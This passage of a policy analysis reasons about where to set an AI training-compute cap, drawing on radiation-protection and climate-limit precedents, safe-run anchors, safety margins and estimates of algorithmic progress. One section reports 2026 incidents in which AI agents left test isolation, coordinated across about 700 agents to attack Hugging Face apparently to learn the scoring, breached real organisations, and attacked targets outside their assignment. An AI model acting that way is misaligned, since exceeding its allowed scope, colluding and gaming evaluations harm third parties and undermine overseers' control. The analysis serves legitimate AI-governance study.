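Critics of the linear model think it exaggerates the danger. Hargraves, in *Strength of Association*, says natural background radiation already gives people about 3.7 mSv a year. He would allow 2 mSv a day, 730 times the present limit for the public, because data collected by another critic show no reliably observable cancer harm below about 20 mSv a day. But going by the table, a group of a few thousand people could show no detectable harm even if the linear model were right. His argument about timing is better. The bomb survivors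 received their dose in an instant, whereas cells can repair some of the damage from slow exposure, and the NRC accepts that this repair complicates the linear model.

Evidence from slow exposure does not support a high threshold, though. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancer rose by about 5% for every 100 mSv a worker had accumulated. The researchers did not know how much each worker smoked. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv.

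### The American review

In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the linear model, partly on the theory that low doses are good for people. It rejected them in 2021 for lack of compelling evidence. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be necessary.

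The NRC's July 2026 proposal kept the linear model because the agency could find no alternative that scientists agreed on and regulators could use. The agency also decided against relying on a simple pass-or-fail limit, which would need a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, because it concluded that the evidence doesn't support one. Thresholds for other kinds of harm have also become less certain. Cataracts seem to occur at lower doses than experts once believed, and some research suggests that they have no threshold.

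The proposal would remove ALARA from the regulations. The NRC objects that inspectors and companies came to treat any available reduction in dose as compulsory, "without a reasonable stopping point". In its place the NRC would set a series of dose levels below the limit, with stricter precautions at each one.

The agency's published figures don't support its claim that its use of ALARA "may very well contribute to more societal harm" than the low doses themselves, by holding back nuclear power. Its draft analysis estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, although that leaves out benefits the agency could not quantify, such as reactors that companies might build sooner.

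*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the standards for workers and the public "are not changing". The basic limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within bounds, and would let facilities apply for higher public limits case by case. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) warns that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the agency confirmed the science behind the linear model while weakening the protection based on it (*NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*).

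The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, a decision that drew mixed reactions from Congress and nuclear experts, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In March, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that NRC officials expected to have their rules ready by the order's deadline of 23 November 2026. By September, public comment on the radiation proposal had closed and the agency planned to publish the final rule on 17 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

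### What a compute cap can borrow from radiation protection

The NRC rejected a pass-or-fail limit because, after decades of research on millions of exposed people, it still could not defend a boundary between safe and dangerous radiation doses. That makes it harder to present a compute cap as the boundary between safe and dangerous training. Supporters of a cap can defend the weaker claim behind the 1991 limit for workers, that the cap keeps risk at a level society has decided to accept, but they would have to say what that level is.

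The method for setting the slope is harder to apply to compute. In the linear model, researchers draw a line to zero from at least one dose at which they have measured the harm. For radiation, they had data from atomic bomb survivors. No training run has caused a catastrophe, so there is no measured harm from which to draw a line for compute.

A straight line would not be cautious here, because when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, it puts almost all of the risk close to the top. In the running example, whose figures are invented, the chance that danger begins below 10^28 FLOP is 50%. A straight line from there to zero gives a chance of 0.005% at 10^24 and 0.5% at 10^26, while the worked distribution gives 0.4% and 9% at those levels. The linear model has a reputation for caution because the alternative for radiation is usually a threshold.

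Radiation regulators can also correct their mistakes. An overdose usually harms one worker or a few, cancers take years to develop, and doctors can count them. The ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to 20 after more evidence came in. If a compute cap is too high, the regulator may learn this from the harm caused by a single training run.

The experience with ALARA applies most directly to AI. A similar duty would require developers to use as little compute as they reasonably could, even below the cap, and every developer would argue with inspectors about what was reasonable. The NRC's replacement, which sets fixed levels that each trigger more precautions, is easier to check. The treaties that require approval or a licence well below the level they ban already work this way.

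### Climate: a limit that came before the evidence

The 2 °C limit on global warming began as a rule of thumb. In the 1970s William Nordhaus pointed out that a rise of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside the range of the previous several hundred thousand years. He admitted that this was an unsatisfactory way to set a standard.

Scientists advising the German government made the reasoning more explicit in 1995. They estimated that the Earth's average temperature had peaked at 16.1 °C during the last warm period between ice ages, then added half a degree of tolerance to get a limit of 16.6 °C, about 2 °C above the temperature before industrialisation. Like a toxicologist, they started from the highest level that had done no unacceptable harm, but they set their limit slightly above that level, whereas a toxicologist would have set it below.

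The European Union's governments adopted a warming limit of 2 °C in 1996, and countries accepted it at the United Nations climate talks in Cancún in 2010. No scientific body had identified 2 °C as the point where danger begins. In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the space physicist Charles Kennel called for abandoning the limit, partly because no government could be held to a global average it did not control.

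Small island states pressed for a lower limit because rising seas threaten their existence at less than 2 °C. A review for the UN talks concluded in 2015 that governments should not think of 2 °C as a guardrail up to which everyone is safe. In the Paris Agreement later that year, countries agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, estimated that warm-water coral reefs would decline by 70–90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C. Harm was already increasing below both limits, so setting them was a political choice about how much harm to accept.

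### Carbon budgets

Scientists can turn a temperature limit into a limit on emissions because warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. In simplified form, the remaining carbon budget is

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − warming expected from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne

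If warming is 0.3 °C below the limit and other gases will add 0.1 °C (both figures are invented), the remaining carbon dioxide budget is about 440 billion tonnes at the central estimate, with a likely range of 320 to 740 billion. Because a single figure would not show this uncertainty, in 2021 the IPCC gave separate budgets for different chances of staying within a limit, counted from the start of 2020.

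| Chance of staying within the limit | Budget for 1.5 °C (billion tonnes) | Budget for 2 °C (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 650 | 1,700 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,350 |
| 67% | 400 | 1,150 |
| 83% | 300 | 900 |

People emit around 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Raising the chance of staying within 1.5 °C from 50% to 83% therefore shrinks the remaining carbon budget by about five years of emissions. Governments can disagree about which probability to aim for without disputing the science.

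The same presentation would suit a compute cap, and the worked distribution is a version of it. But the IPCC's probabilities come from physics, more than a century of temperature records and several independent lines of evidence, and the probabilities for compute have no such basis. A treaty that stated a 90% chance of safety at some number of FLOP would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

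### What overshoot did to the limit

The carbon budget for 1.5 °C has nearly run out. In 2024, for the first time, the average temperature over a calendar year was more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. One such year does not breach the Paris limit, which refers to a long-term average. The Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists, estimated in late 2025 that 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide remained for an even chance of staying within the limit, or about four years of emissions at the 2025 rate. The UN's environment programme expected the world to pass 1.5 °C within a decade.

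As the world neared 1.5 °C of warming, governments kept the limit but began to treat it as one that could be exceeded temporarily. At the 2025 climate talks in Brazil, they spoke of limiting how far and for how long temperatures exceed 1.5 °C. The limit was also gaining legal weight, as the International Court of Justice described it that year as the agreed primary temperature goal. Critics say that allowing a temporary overshoot lets governments put off emissions cuts by relying on machines and forests to remove carbon dioxide later, on a scale that nobody has achieved.

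Overshooting a temperature limit is partly reversible. Removing enough carbon dioxide would lower the average temperature, although extinct species and much of the lost ice would not come back. Climate negotiators also had decades of warning, because warming builds slowly and thermometers record it as it happens. A treaty on training compute can't safely treat its cap as a target to return to after an overshoot, because there would be no similar chance to recover.

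The climate limit has still been useful without a scientific threshold. Almost 200 governments disagreed about how much warming was dangerous but agreed on a number, which gave scientists and courts something to measure policies against. Negotiators on compute could also agree on a number without first settling where danger begins. They would avoid Victor and Kennel's objection that no single country causes the global temperature, so nobody in particular breaks the Paris limit. A training run above a cap has an identifiable developer and takes place in a country that may have agreed to prevent it.

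## Using the largest runs observed to be safe as the starting point

Toxicologists start from the highest dose that did no visible harm, and a regulator can choose a starting point for a compute cap in much the same way. Suppose companies have trained models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, many people have used them, and no unacceptable harm has followed. Another run of that size with the same methods should produce a similar model. Forbidding it would give up some benefit and prevent very little harm, so the cap should be 5 × 10^26 FLOP or higher. For this, the regulator needs a record of past runs but hardly needs an estimate of where danger begins.

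*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this approach as one option for deciding which planned models a regulator should cover. The regulator would exempt any new model expected to perform worse than the most capable models that developers had shown to lack dangerous capabilities. The paper does not recommend this option over the alternatives, because it is hard to tell in advance which new models will perform worse. A new model can use less compute than an old one and still perform better if it has a better algorithm or better data. The information a regulator needs to judge this may be secret and hard to interpret.

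### Adding a safe run to the worked example

The running example has a median onset of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, which gives a 19% chance that danger begins below 5 × 10^26. Now suppose that runs up to that size have proved safe (another invented figure). The regulator removes the 19% and scales up the rest so that it adds to 100%. Below 5 × 10^26 the hazard rate is now zero, so raising the cap that far adds no risk. Just above it, the hazard rate is the probability density at that point divided by the chance that danger begins higher up:

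0.183 ÷ 0.807 = 0.23 per order of magnitude

Raising the cap above the largest run observed to be safe is worthwhile only if the loss ratio is above 0.23. At any smaller ratio, the best cap equals the size of that run. At a loss ratio of 0.01, the cap rises more than 300-fold, from 10^24.2 to 5 × 10^26. Few people would defend a ratio above 0.23. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption would not raise the ratio above about 0.17.

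The standard deviation used to move the cap by orders of magnitude, but now it hardly matters. The hazard rate just above the safe run is 0.19, 0.22 or 0.18 for standard deviations of 1, 2 or 3 orders of magnitude. The median matters only when it is very far away, as the table shows for a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Median onset | Chance of an onset below 5 × 10^26, before the safe record | Hazard rate just above 5 × 10^26 | Best cap at a loss ratio of 0.01 |
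|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 42% | 0.45 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 10^28 | 19% | 0.23 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 10^29 | 6% | 0.09 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 10^30 | 1% | 0.02 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 10^31 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

Two people whose median estimates of where danger begins differ by a factor of a thousand could therefore agree on the cap. That is the best reason for negotiators who will never agree on that threshold to start from the largest runs observed to be safe.

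### How sure the verdict has to be

That calculation treats an uneventful record as proof of safety. Let m be the chance that a dangerous model of this size would have gone unnoticed so far. The regulator should multiply the probability below 5 × 10^26 by m instead of deleting it. The hazard rate just below the line is then 0.23 × m, and the cap should stay at the largest safe run only if that rate is no higher than the loss ratio. This requires m to be below about 4% at a ratio of 0.01 and below about 0.4% at 0.001, so people who fear a catastrophe more need a more reliable verdict that the runs were safe.

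| Chance that a dangerous model went unnoticed | Best cap at a loss ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 4% or less | 5 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 5 × 10^25 |
| 25% | 9 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100% (the record counts for nothing) | 1.4 × 10^24 |

The table assumes that m is the same for every model below the line. People have had longer to study the smaller models, so the cap should probably fall a little less than the table shows.

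Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a model with no discovered severe risks could be labelled "no severe risk" after a monitoring period of, for example, 12 months. How much a year without incident proves depends on how quickly danger would show. With an invented 20% chance of showing danger each month, a dangerous model would get through a year undetected 7% of the time, and through 14 months about 4% of the time. If the monthly chance were 10%, also an invented figure, it would take 30 months to reach 4%. Any such waiting period also means that the largest run to have completed it is older, and probably smaller, than the largest run overall.

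A lack of incidents is weaker evidence that a model is safe when the developer restricts what users can do. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. Uneventful public use is evidence about the model with those safeguards, but a cap at the same size would let other developers train similar models without them.

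A developer's tests can also miss an ability that a model already has. According to MIRI, test results may not carry over to real use, testers may not draw out a model's full ability, and the tests may leave out broader interactions with AI systems.

Anderljung and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, better prompts and software built around a model can bring out abilities that tests before release missed. They suggest repeating a light risk assessment about every three months and keeping the power to withdraw a model quickly. But a model cannot be withdrawn once its weights are public, and another developer can take a published model that is below the threshold and train it past that level. They therefore suggest some minimal requirements for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. Scher and colleagues would apply their post-training limit to any further training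 of a model made before the agreement.

The safe record covers models made with the methods of their day. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of that year does what took 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, and in the running example it has a 12% chance of crossing the onset. MIRI's rule that approved runs may use only older algorithms would reduce this problem by keeping new runs similar to the old ones. The observed-safe argument is much stronger in a treaty with such a rule than in one that limits only FLOP.

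### The largest runs have no published size

To set a cap at the size of the largest safe run, a regulator has to know that size, and no confident public estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. An overestimate is dangerous. If a regulator believed the largest safe run had used 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP when it had used 5 × 10^26, the cap would be three times too high, with the same 12% chance of crossing the onset of danger.

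A treaty could require developers to declare their past runs, but a company that wanted a high cap would have a reason to exaggerate their size. Inspectors could check the declarations against chip records and electricity bills. They would also have to count old runs the same way the treaty counts new ones. If the count for old runs included the training of a larger teacher model and the count for new runs did not, the cap could be a hundred times too permissive.

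The regulator could instead use only models whose size outsiders can estimate. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Since 2025, anyone has been able to download them, remove their safeguards and try to improve them. Their record is therefore better evidence than that of a larger model behind a company's filters. That record supports a cap about a hundred times lower than the example's.

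### What the 2026 incidents do to the record

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

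Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber risk in its safety rules. The UK's AISI then tested a pre-release version with its cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

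Whether these models still count as safe depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. If it is meant to prevent AI systems that can attack well-defended networks, danger has probably begun already, and the cap belongs below the smallest model that has shown this ability. If it is meant to prevent a permanent loss of human control, none of the incidents came close to that, since the harm was limited and people stopped it. *The Closing Window* (2026), published the month after the Hugging Face attack, would still let people use existing AI systems because they are "not catastrophically dangerous".

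The incidents are also evidence about m, the chance that a danger goes unnoticed. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack that began on 11 July. Anthropic's breaches went back to April and became public at the end of July. If companies can take days or months to notice that their models have broken into a network, it is hard to defend an m below 4% for models only a few months old.

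On the other hand, the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability with faulty isolation, so they are partly evidence about containment and only weak evidence of how much compute is dangerous. But a regulator who bases a cap on past runs must be able to call those runs safe. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It seems right to treat the largest models of 2026 as unproven and to base the cap on older ones.

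### Why MIRI goes down to 10^24

MIRI accepts much of the observed-safe argument. Scher and colleagues write that the performance of existing models shows how much compute appears safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. They justify exempting runs below 10^22 from approval partly by noting that models of that size have so far seemed innocuous. Before the 2026 incidents, MIRI also believed that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It still proposes a cap far below the frontier, because Scher and colleagues want "breathing room" for better algorithms and MIRI thinks the judgment that existing models are not yet dangerous is unreliable. MIRI hopes that the unacceptable level of ability is higher than that of the best existing model, but it does not know how much higher, and it describes staying below the frontier as a precaution.

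MIRI doesn't derive 10^24 from a formula. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds and warns readers to treat its numbers only as guesses. But two calculations come out close to 10^24. After one to two years of threefold annual progress, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B with 0.4 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In the running example, a regulator with a loss ratio of 0.01 who saw a one-in-four chance of having missed a danger would choose 9 × 10^24, and two years of the same progress would reduce that to 10^24. So MIRI's figure is reasonable for someone who trusts only the models of known size or seriously doubts the record. Someone who trusted a safe record up to 5 × 10^26 would get about 5.6 × 10^25 after the same two years.

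The main objection to such a low cap is that it forbids runs like those companies have already completed many times. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. If danger starts at some level of compute, repeating those runs with the same methods should be harmless. But if each run carries its own small risk, the record is less reassuring, because at 95% confidence fifty harmless models are compatible with a risk of up to 6% per model, and a hundred with up to 3%. A cap at the frontier would also let many more developers train models of that size, which adds to MIRI's worry that the spread of systems able to do AI research would make limits on research harder to verify.

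Scher and colleagues also cite arms treaties that set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 led the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. These treaties are an imperfect precedent because they destroyed weapons, while MIRI's would leave existing models in use. Many of those models have public weights, so nobody could recall them anyway. Members of MIRI's treaty would therefore give up less than countries did under disarmament, but they would also have less protection if the judgment that existing models are safe were wrong.

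### Caps at or above the frontier

Other proposals start nearer the frontier or above it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting models trained with less than about 10^26 FLOP from regulation, so that small companies and universities would know they were not covered. A run of that size would have cost around $100 million or more in 2023. GPT-4, the first model past 10^25, had come out that March, so the exemption allowed more training compute than had been used for any model with a safety record. A threshold that high is easier to defend for an exemption, which a regulator can withdraw, than for a ban meant to keep the world just short of catastrophe.

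*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both propose a cap of 10^27, twice the size of the largest safe run in the example. Training a model right up to that cap would carry about a 7% chance of crossing the onset. At a loss ratio of 0.01, the expected loss would be about 25 times the value of the extra compute. A supporter of a 10^27 cap must either assume a much higher median onset, as in the last row of the first table, or be confident that the licences and registration both plans require from 10^25 upwards would stop a dangerous run before it finished.

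Anderljung and colleagues also describe a rule that updates as larger models are found to be safe. Developers would avoid large jumps in ability, and a standard could define a large jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for better algorithms. If the standard allowed a threefold step each year and algorithms also improved threefold each year, the adjustment would cancel the step. The limit in FLOP would not change, although each year's models would still be more capable than the last. Somebody would also have to declare the previous model safe before each step, which could take a year or more if the monitoring period were 12 months.

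## Setting the safety margin

A cap set at the compute of the largest run observed to be safe becomes less safe every year as training methods improve. A regulator can allow for this by setting the cap below that level. The gap between the two is the safety margin, and its size depends mostly on how long the cap has to last and how fast methods improve.

### What the margin has to cover

Better methods are one of several things a margin has to allow for. The table gives an allowance for each, applied to the example's anchor of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The tenfold factor comes from the earlier calculation, in which a 10% chance of an unnoticed danger lowered the best cap tenfold at a loss ratio of 0.01. The other factors are invented.

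| What could go wrong | Assumption in the example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The safe record is mistaken | 10% chance that nobody noticed a danger | 10 |
| The FLOP count is mistaken | the anchor run was a third of its declared size | 3 |
| People get more out of a model after training | the estimated rate of progress misses some of these gains | 3 |
| Developers find better training methods | two years at sixfold a year | 36 |

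The factors multiply to 3,240, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, which puts the cap at about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying them is cautious because it assumes that every error goes in the wrong direction. Each factor can be revised separately, like the parts of the toxicologists' factor of 100. A reliable count of the anchor's FLOP would remove one factor of 3 and triple the cap.

Only the allowance for better methods has to grow with time. It is a factor of 36 for two years and 7,776 for five, so it is larger than the others for any cap meant to last more than a year or two.

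### How long a margin lasts

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by a every year. After t years, a run at the cap can do what took a^t times as much compute at the start. A margin of M is used up when a^t equals M, which gives

years bought = log(M) / log(a)

A hundredfold margin at threefold progress lasts 2 ÷ 0.477, or about 4.2 years. The table covers most of the range of published rates.

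| Yearly factor of progress | Tenfold margin | Hundredfold margin | Thousandfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The time a safety margin adds grows only with the logarithm of the margin, so a larger margin adds less time than people tend to expect. If progress is sixfold a year, halving the cap adds less than five months.

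### Estimates of the yearly rate

The threefold figure in MIRI's treaty comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected perplexity scores for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more training text. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, and that each effect grows by a constant percentage a year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two. To take invented figures, if better methods doubled the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective text every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

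"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The study covers only pre-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability instead of loss. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and placed 179 models on it. Next they took three families of Llama models from Meta, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and measured k, the gain in capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Then they measured how much capability the best models gained each year beyond what their extra compute explained, a quantity they call Δb. The yearly factor is

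e^(Δb / k) = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Using the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models raises the central figure to 9.

A month later, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls once one developer has reached it. For each of a dozen score levels on a public index of benchmarks, Aaron Scher, who was also the lead author of MIRI's treaty text, fitted a line through the models that had reached the level with less training compute than any model before them. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average weighted by his judgement of the data at each level was about 60-fold. His own estimate for the following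 year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The slopes at individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and a critic in the comments on the full post argued that this spread made the method unreliable. The critic suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both, which cut the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted this and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

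Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach a score of 65 on the index with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP with which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached 65.9. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested. Checking the prediction would require scores from the 2025 version of the index, since Scher expected its benchmarks to change.

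Later work has not narrowed the range. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 studies, guessed that the rate was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The same essay uses updated data to widen the interval around the 2024 estimate to between 1.5- and 64-fold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year.

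| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | compute to match GPT-2's loss | 2.5 | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | compute to reach a given pre-training loss | about 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | compute to reach a given benchmark ability | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | training efficiency from software alone | 6.3 | – |
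| Epoch AI | one researcher's judgement, all training compute | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| MIRI | catch-up with abilities already reached | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds that estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude across sources. Cunningham and colleagues include the rate inside the companies among the three things they most want the companies to disclose.

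### Why the estimates disagree

The low figures come from studies of loss, which leave out post-training and reasoning. Estimates based on benchmarks include some of those gains, but probably also some improvement that isn't real, because developers tune new models to do well on popular tests and a reasoning model's score partly reflects the compute it uses at run time.

Catch-up progress is also usually faster than progress at the frontier. A developer catching up knows the goal is possible, can often read how others reached it, and can use distillation. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 2025 study excluded models identified as distilled, while Scher included them, reasoning that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

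Even the lower figures are hard to explain by new algorithms alone. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, but Ho thinks that their designs are not so different. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some improvements save more compute in larger runs.

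*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the second explanation. Its experiments found the transformer 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the paper estimates about 20-fold progress over ten years, or 1.3-fold a year. The 2024 estimate implies 22,000-fold, or 2.7-fold a year. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the paper's figures for modern runs extrapolate across several orders of magnitude.

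### Which rate a cap needs

A cap is supposed to stop anyone from training a model much more capable than the anchor. The pre-training figure of 3 is therefore too low, because a developer under the cap can also use better data, better post-training and longer reasoning.

Scher's 60 is probably too high for this purpose. Distillation lets a small model approach its teacher's ability but does little to help it surpass the teacher, so as long as every teacher has already been judged safe, this part of catch-up progress doesn't bring danger closer. The catch-up rate matters much more if somebody has already trained a dangerous model, because it indicates how soon others could copy that model with less compute. It would also matter to a regulator trying to keep existing abilities from spreading.

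Frontier progress with every stage of training counted is the closest match, and estimates put it at about 6 to 10 times a year. Ho's interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year, so a hundredfold margin might last anywhere from 1.2 to 6.6 years. Planning with 90% confidence would mean assuming the margin lasts only 1.2 years.

### The example over five years

Suppose negotiators want one fixed cap for five years, starting from the anchor of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and allowing only for better methods.

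| Yearly factor of progress | Margin for five years | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 243 | 10^24.3 |
| 6 | 7,776 | 10^22.8 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10^21.7 |
| 20 | 3.2 million | 10^20.2 |
| 60 | 780 million | 10^17.8 |

At threefold progress, the cap is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's. At sixfold progress, it is 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about seven weeks. At sixtyfold progress, a single H100 would reach the cap in eleven minutes, so a treaty would in effect have to ban AI training. None of these caps includes the allowances for a mistaken safe record, a mistaken count or gains after training.

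The result is a strong argument against fixing a cap for five years and relying only on its safety margin, since either progress has to slow or the cap has to be lowered.

### Whether progress would slow under a cap

If a treaty halved the rate on a logarithmic scale, from 6-fold to 2.4-fold a year, a hundredfold margin would last 5.1 years instead of 2.6. The five-year cap in the example would rise from 10^22.8 to 10^24.8, so slowing research by half would permit 100 times as much compute, a large gain for negotiators who dislike low caps.

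MIRI would restrict research. *The Closing Window* argues that governments will probably need such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. It suggests that inspectors track researchers and interview them regularly, which may be practical because relatively few people can advance the frontier. The scheme would be less effective if researchers moved to countries that refuse inspections, or if governments ran classified programmes. Limits on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

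A cap might also slow progress by itself. If many improvements help mainly in large runs, developers limited to small runs would benefit less and find it harder to learn which ideas work at scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho guesses that large gains at a fixed level of training compute are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them already. But Ho also notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Given this and Peter Barnett's earlier finding that caps alone would probably slow innovation little, it would be unwise to count on a cap to slow progress much without research limits.

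Software progress could even speed up under a training cap, because the cap does not restrict the compute that companies use to run AI systems as researchers. Tadepalli models AI research with that compute and the number of human researchers both fixed, and finds that software progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful that this is happening now. They calculate that, for progress to keep accelerating, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%, and they estimate the recent figure at about 9%, though rising. Neither model deals with a training cap, but both are a reason not to assume, when setting the margin, that progress will never exceed its measured past rate.

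### A fixed cap or a falling one

Instead of leaving five years of margin at the start, a treaty could set a higher cap and lower it every year. The table assumes sixfold progress a year and a falling cap that always leaves one year of margin. The last two columns show what happens if progress is actually twentyfold a year. They give the size of the run, as a multiple of the safe anchor, that would have been needed with the methods available at the start to match a run at the cap by the end of each year.

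| Year | Falling cap (FLOP) | Fixed cap (FLOP) | Falling cap, true rate 20 | Fixed cap, true rate 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 11 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 37 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 120 | 21 |
| 5 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 410 | 410 |

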